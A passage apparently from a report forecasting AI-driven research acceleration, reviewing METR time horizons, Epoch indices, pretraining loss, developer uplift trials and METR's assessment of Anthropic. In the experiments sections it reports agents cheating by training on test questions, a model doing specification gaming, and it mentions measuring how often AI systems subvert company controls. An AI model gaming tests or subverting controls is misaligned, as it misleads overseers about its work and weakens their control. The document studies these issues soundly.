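- **The spread of gains beyond AI research.** If scores on AI research tasks rise much faster than scores on work without checkable answers, Tadepalli's objection gains weight.

Ord shows that even good measurements of returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the forecaster also assumes how returns will behave beyond that range. If r were 1.3 this year, it could still fall below 1 before AI became superintelligent.

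## Trends in benchmark scores

Estimating the feedback loop's strength requires a measure of how fast AI is improving. Most public measures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark trends are better evidence of when SAR might arrive than of how fast progress would be afterward, because people still did much of the research behind every model so far. But if the loop is already gaining strength, the scores should show some sign of it before AI takes over the research completely.

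### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by paying skilled people to complete timed tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, which a few very slow attempts don't distort much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

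Each AI then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the task's length in human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives p = 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives p = 0.8.

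METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. That ratio implies a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about 45%. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and about a third of 20-hour tasks. If the same curve held at 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about three minutes for this AI. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

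A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker.

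### The November 2026 results

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025.

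*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, had already put the faster pace of growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget many times over in a year, but a large one can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. By November the pace had neither slowed nor quickened further, so the record so far looks like one speed-up followed by a steady rate.

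Measurement has become harder because test suites contain few tasks that the best models can't do. In January, METR doubled its number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. With so few unsolved tasks, METR could estimate the model's time horizon only imprecisely, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current rate.

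Harder tasks take more human labor to benchmark. METR typically times about four attempts per task, so 50 tasks of 27 hours each would take 5,400 hours of skilled work. Open-ended tasks also need people to grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The newest models had nevertheless risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

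METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could bias the growth rate.

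Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also represent a larger gain at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was only about four minutes, so part of the early growth probably overstates how much models improved. The growth since early 2025 has all been above 30 minutes, so this objection does little to weaken the recent trend. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again beyond the longest tasks in the data.

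### Extrapolating from 27 hours

The end of 2028 is about 25 months after METR's November report. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double nearly seven more times by then, taking the best public model from 27 hours to about 3,300 hours, or about 20 months of full-time human work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the model would reach about 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work.

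Neither answer gives a date for SAR. The AI Futures Project doesn't know which horizon would correspond even to AC, and Cotra doubts that the measure remains meaningful at such long horizons. Teams routinely split up a project that would take one person a year, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. A 50% horizon of 80 hours is about six months away at the faster rate and 11 months away at the slower one, though reliable success would take longer.

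Cotra thinks splitting a six-month project into shorter tasks probably won't fully work, since dividing it cleanly enough might itself take two months. Two months is about 320 hours of work, a task length the faster trend reaches around the end of 2027 and the slower trend a year later. Choosing 80 or 320 hours as the threshold therefore matters about as much as choosing between the two growth rates, and METR's data can't show which threshold is right. METR's tasks also leave out much of what SAR requires, above all the research taste needed to choose a direction when no program can score the choice.

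Cotra's forecasts show how unstable extrapolation can be over a much shorter period. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, it was over 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to the January guess. But METR used harder tasks than Cotra had in mind, so its result doesn't show that the revision was a mistake.

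### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI reduces the dependence on any one set of tasks. Like METR's curve, it draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a mathematics index built to be comparable with the ECI. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

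p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

If a question has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, a model at 150 has a 50% chance of answering it, a model at 170 has 88%, and a model at 190 has 98%. Such questions separate the first two models well but the last two poorly, so the index stays informative only if it keeps adding harder tests. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because its scale isn't tied to human time, as METR's is. The drawback is that a gain of ten points on the ECI has no everyday meaning.

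Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, beating the previous record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra, as Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* that month. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the frontier gained 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. That is above the earlier trend, and two companies reaching the same level in one month makes a fluke less likely. It is still only a few months of data. (Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses contains more coding and agent tasks.)

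In its April report, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. On every measure except WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

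A pair of straight lines means that progress sped up once, as it would with a new training method. A curve that bends upwards throughout would mean that progress keeps speeding up, which matters a great deal for takeoff because a feedback loop would have that effect. Several upward-bending curves fitted individual measures about as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't identify the growth rate precisely.

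Scores from individual companies support the new training method as an explanation for the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 break in the ECI came from OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's models kept to their old slope until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled too. Each company therefore sped up once, about a year apart. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's break, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which came later there. If so, some of the acceleration that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) linked to AI's help with research came from the training method instead. A second break at either company without a new training method would be much harder to explain this way.

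### Pretraining loss

Companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

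In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. By contrast, standard scaling laws imply that each further doubling of computing power reduces loss by less than the one before.

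One possible explanation for the break is AI's own contribution to research, and this is the explanation that matters for a short takeoff. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model that ended this period arrived around the time of the break, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. The commenter doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

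OpenAI's loss has fallen by roughly 0.2 since 2022, an average of about 0.045 a year. If the recent drop was a backlog clearing, the rate of decline should settle near that average, which is about twice the old rate and less than a third of the current one. If AI is driving the drop, the rate should stay at 0.156 a year or increase. A few more models should be enough to tell which explanation is right.

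The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this, but that change came well before 2026, so it can't have caused the break.

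A more serious limitation is that loss doesn't measure the effect of anything done after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which later training greatly improved OpenAI's models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

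The mismatch has now reversed. Loss has broken sharply from its trend, but the ECI and METR's own capability index have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. If so, better prediction of each token would not translate directly into better results on long tasks. Until the other measures also break from their trends, the loss record is strong evidence of faster pretraining at one company but weak evidence of faster progress overall.

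Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling. Companies split text differently and test on different samples, so a forecaster should compare the shapes of the two curves, not their levels.

### Worn-out tests and checkable answers

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems let scores rise without any gain in ability, while faulty tests make scores level off even though ability is still rising.

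FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a stricter standard by testing whether a project's maintainer would accept the AI's change. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. Scores still have plenty of room to rise, but a benchmark a few weeks old can't show whether progress has sped up. Forecasters usually have to choose between old tests on which the best models score near the maximum and new tests with no history of scores.

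Companies also train for the abilities that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, which are easy targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that companies haven't focused on. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in the trend reliably. Still, the lack of acceleration is what one would expect if the gains were narrower than the headline trend suggests. OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks from OpenAI's own staff than on METR's original suite.

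Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics mistake low scores for slow improvement. In one benchmark, models grade arguments in philosophy and AI safety, and their grades are getting steadily closer to those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continued, they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Scores on a test of research taste, in which models design experiments that use as little computing power as possible, began rising faster around the start of 2026. Todd concludes that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check.

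These results count against the view that AI improves only at code and mathematics. But they cover only tasks that someone has found a way to score, for example by agreement with experts' grades or by computing power saved. The most important research decisions, such as which line of work to spend a year on, still have no such score. Todd allows that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, another new test.

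If AI reached SAR while other fields were two years behind, progress in those fields would have to at least double its pace for superintelligence to follow within a year. If automated research made them advance four times as fast, the lag would last six months. Todd's argument therefore supports a short takeoff only if progress in those fields accelerates after SAR.

### Which patterns would count

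The strongest benchmark evidence for a short takeoff would be doubling times that keep shrinking while computing power grows at a steady rate. If the supply of chips were also growing faster, that alone could explain the acceleration. For Davidson, the key question about the loop is whether progress accelerates with computing power held fixed. A constant doubling time, even a very short one, would mostly be evidence that SAR will arrive sooner, rather than evidence for a short takeoff.

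Distinguishing a constant doubling time from a shrinking one takes time. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, six doublings take almost 22 months. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, six would take about 17 months, and the sixth alone would take just over two. That five-month difference is well within the 13 months of uncertainty on the single estimate for Opus 4.6. Only results from a series of models, measured on tasks long enough to be difficult for them, could reveal the acceleration before it was nearly over.

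Agreement across measures would strengthen the evidence for a trend, because the measures have different weaknesses. The time horizon depends on a few long tasks, the ECI depends on which tests it includes, and pretraining loss reflects only one stage of training.

| Measure | Recent rate | Would favour a short takeoff | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Each doubling is quicker than the last | A return to about 7 months |
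| ECI | About 19 points a year since GPT-5 | Yearly gains keep growing | A return to the slope before reasoning models, about half of 14 points a year |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls by 0.156 a year | The fall steepens again, with no backlog to explain it | A slope of about 0.045 or less |
| Tasks that are hard to check | About two years behind, in Todd's view | The lag shrinks | Gains only on checkable tasks |

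The outcomes in the last two columns are not equally strong evidence. A return to the older slopes would make SAR less likely before the end of 2031 and would suggest that AI's help with research has so far added little. It would be weaker evidence about what happens once people no longer set the pace, since the loop may be weak now because they still do. If gains were confined to checkable tasks, SAR would still be possible, but the step from there to superintelligence would be slower. Sustained acceleration in every row would be difficult to explain without a strengthening loop, though a new training method that several companies adopted at once could produce the same pattern for a year or so, as reasoning models did.

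## Controlled experiments on AI's contribution to research

A benchmark trend can show that AI is improving faster without showing why. More chips, a new training method and AI's own help with research could all cause the same acceleration. A controlled experiment can isolate AI's help. Researchers randomly assign people to do comparable work with or without AI, or with a stronger or weaker model. If one group is faster by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely cause. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the gain in speed or productivity from working with AI.

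Like benchmark trends, uplift today is mostly evidence about when SAR will arrive. Separate proposed experiments, on computing power and data, would provide more evidence about the speed of progress after SAR.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose not to use AI.

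Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. An error that large matters for any forecast that relies on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the trial was under way. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the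 trial.

Other experiments had found that AI helped. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, and the less experienced developers gained most. But developers can complete more tasks by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomizing them. Their developers also knew their code very well and worked to high standards, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold in other settings or for later models.

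### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. It cut task time by 4% for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

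METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users stayed away. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

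Suppose developers withhold from the trial tasks that make up 30% of their working hours, and AI would do those tasks ten times as fast. If AI saves 6% of the time on the rest, the trial would measure a 6% saving, while the saving across all their work would be about 31%. METR thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. But the missing developers and tasks are the ones that matter most to a forecast of automated research.

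Some developers also now run several AI agents at once. They start one, work on something else while it runs, and then can't say how long the first task took.

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI but vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

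That is a large gain between two models released within months of each other. But it comes from a pilot with a single task whose result can be scored by timing, and it doesn't show how much either model adds compared with no AI. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether uplift is growing, and forecasters would learn more about the feedback loop from that than from any single figure.

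### Passing tests and passing review

Work that AI finishes quickly may still need a lot of correction. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu and two colleagues asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether AI or a person had written each change.

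The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. To make that adjustment, the researchers mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50% on the adjusted scale. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

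The gap may also be widening, since the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores. But that difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available on release, so it is weak evidence that benchmarks overstate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what AI can do, and thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The benchmark's tests can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that this happened in at least 59.4% of the problems OpenAI audited, though the audit covered only problems that models often failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject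 everything the tests rejected. It found only one exception among 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI's audit suggests that the assumption was too harsh on the models.

People who work faster with AI may also understand the work less well. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* describes a 2026 experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of a typical task, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. In a research project, someone may later have to fill that gap in understanding.

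### AI against human researchers

Some experiments compare AI working alone with people doing the same tasks. In METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, AI agents and 61 human experts attempted seven machine learning problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts' advantage with more time has since shrunk. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

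PostTrainBench, from March 2026, is closer to the feedback loop because the agents have to improve another AI. Each agent gets a model that has only been pretrained, and has ten hours on one advanced chip to raise the model's score on a given test. The best agent's models averaged about 23%, compared with about 51% for the versions that AI companies had finished training with far more time and computing power. On one narrow test of using software tools, an agent beat the company's version. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

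In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI the safety research problem of finding ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models' performance it closed, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed a human team and came close to a perfect score in five days, for $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

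The experiment shows that AI can search for better methods with few resources when a computer can score every attempt, but also that such a search can produce methods that work only on the problem used for scoring. A takeoff requires gains that carry over to the next frontier model.

Cheating creates a similar problem. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested whether three 2026 models could beat the best known method for quickly training a small image classifier. Claude Fable 5 performed best, but it also did the most specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. If people have to check every result for this, automated research saves them less time.

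Results are weaker on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. They also cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, so a lack of research taste doesn't fully explain its weakness.

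### From faster tasks to faster projects

A large speed-up on some tasks can make only a modest difference to a whole project. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four for writing code, three for waiting for training runs, and three for choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the coding takes 0.8 weeks and the project takes 6.8, so the project is only 1.47 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take six weeks.

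Researchers may adapt, though. If code becomes cheap, they can try several versions of an idea instead of spending days deciding which to build. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa gives a formula that allows for this:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's overall speed-up, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI (0.4 for the ten-week project), and g is the speed-up in coding. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. The σ for computing power and researchers measures the same thing for those two inputs.

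| σ | Overall speed-up if coding is 5 times as fast | Limit with instant coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (code can't replace other work) | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 1.90 | None |
| 2 | 2.60 | None |

Kwa doesn't know which value is right for AI research and tests a range. So even a perfect measurement of coding speed would leave a wide range of possible speed-ups for the researcher.

Uplift is also different from AI-driven acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. In the third row, coding five times as fast makes researchers 1.90 times as productive. If their labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, as in Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case, total effort rises by a factor of 1.90^(1/3), or about 1.24, and AI progress would be only about 24% faster.

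The same arithmetic shows why low uplift now is weak evidence against a short takeoff. At SAR, AI can do the thinking as well as the coding. If all seven weeks of human work in the example became 100 times as fast, the project would take just over three weeks, nearly all of it waiting for training runs. That is a 3.3-fold speedup, about twice what instant coding could provide if σ were 0. The last tasks to be automated can therefore add more speed than all the earlier ones, and a trial in which people still do those last tasks can't measure that gain.

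### Experiments on computing power and data

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data. They propose experiments on the quantities the two sides disagree about, beginning with computing power. A funder could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve AI software.

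If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, a tenfold computing budget should produce about 4.6 times as much progress, assuming progress is proportional to effort. If researchers on small budgets did nearly as well as those on large ones, a fixed stock of chips would hinder a software-driven explosion much less.

The experiment would be more informative if it also varied the number of AI agents each team could use. If σ between labour and computing power is well below 1, extra agents should help teams with large computing budgets much more than teams with small ones, because teams with small budgets couldn't test the extra ideas. If extra agents raised output by at least as large a percentage on small budgets, that would be evidence for an explosion. This design comes closest to the situation after SAR, when labour is plentiful but chips are scarce.

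Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could make most of their discoveries with little computing power. Josephson found that the improvements most useful at scale need the most computing power to discover, which is evidence against this.

Ho and Whitfill's remaining proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, and compare the gains. If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely, because better algorithms alone would achieve less. But they add that AI might also produce and filter the data, which could allow the loop to continue.

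They don't expect these experiments to settle the debate. Testing an improvement at the scale of a frontier model requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for many examples or its inability to keep learning on the job. That would help forecast when SAR arrives, whereas the experiments with computing budgets are about what happens afterwards.

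### Old results and a missing half of the loop

Trials take time to run and publish, and the models change meanwhile. The 2025 trial used tools from February to June of that year, and METR published its follow-up eight months after that period ended. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons more than quadruple in eight months. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 studies of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, all published between 2022 and 2025. None of them tested the models of late 2026. The 19% slowdown is not a measure of current AI, because it comes from models that are now several generations old.

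Small samples make it harder to detect a change. In METR's first trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer across all 16 developers. In the second, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who returned. But the two figures cover different groups, their confidence intervals overlap, and the refusals weakened the second trial. The data are consistent with either a large improvement or a much smaller one.

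These trials also cover only half of the feedback loop, which better sampling wouldn't fix. They measure how much AI helps research, but not how much that research improves the next AI, or whether the next AI then helps more. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* used a small training problem because testing whether a model can create the next generation would be too expensive.

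A full test would follow two companies with the same staff and chips, only one of which used AI, through several generations of models. No company would agree to be the one without AI, and ideas would leak between the two anyway. For the second half of the loop, forecasters have to rely on the records of companies that use AI throughout their research and have no comparison group.

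## Measurements from inside AI companies

Company records are still the most direct evidence about the feedback loop. A company knows which models its researchers use, how they spend their time, how many experiments they run and how good the resulting models are, usually months before anyone outside does. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

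Release dates can therefore hide a change of pace. Anthropic's public models alone would support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old rate. That view doesn't survive the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, as Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

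### Indicators that companies could report

Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and it is unclear how far high scores translate into faster work in a real organisation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose more than a dozen measures, many of which only companies can collect. Several bear directly on a takeoff:

- **How researchers spend their time.** If AI takes over the coding, people should spend more of their hours choosing and checking experiments.
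- **Capital's share of research spending.** A rising share for machines and a falling one for salaries would suggest that AI is replacing labour.
- **How the company divides its computing power.** Without this, outsiders can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more experiments.
- **The number of human researchers.** A company that has reached SAR could let this fall without slowing down.
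- **AI's part in high-stakes decisions.** This is the nearest of the measures to research taste.
- **Staff surveys** about how much AI helps.

Other measures concern oversight, such as how often AI systems subvert the company's controls. According to the paper, none of the measures tracks automation perfectly, so they are most useful together.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR saw scores for unreleased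 models but, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to the models.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it.

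The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is misleading.

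Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They based this on the AECI and other evidence, some of which they couldn't publish, and they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They were less sure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This is compatible with nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's initial break from trend. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to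 implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI at Anthropic can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". METR was therefore measuring a company where people work with AI, which is still some way short of SAR.

### From a doubled pace to AI's contribution

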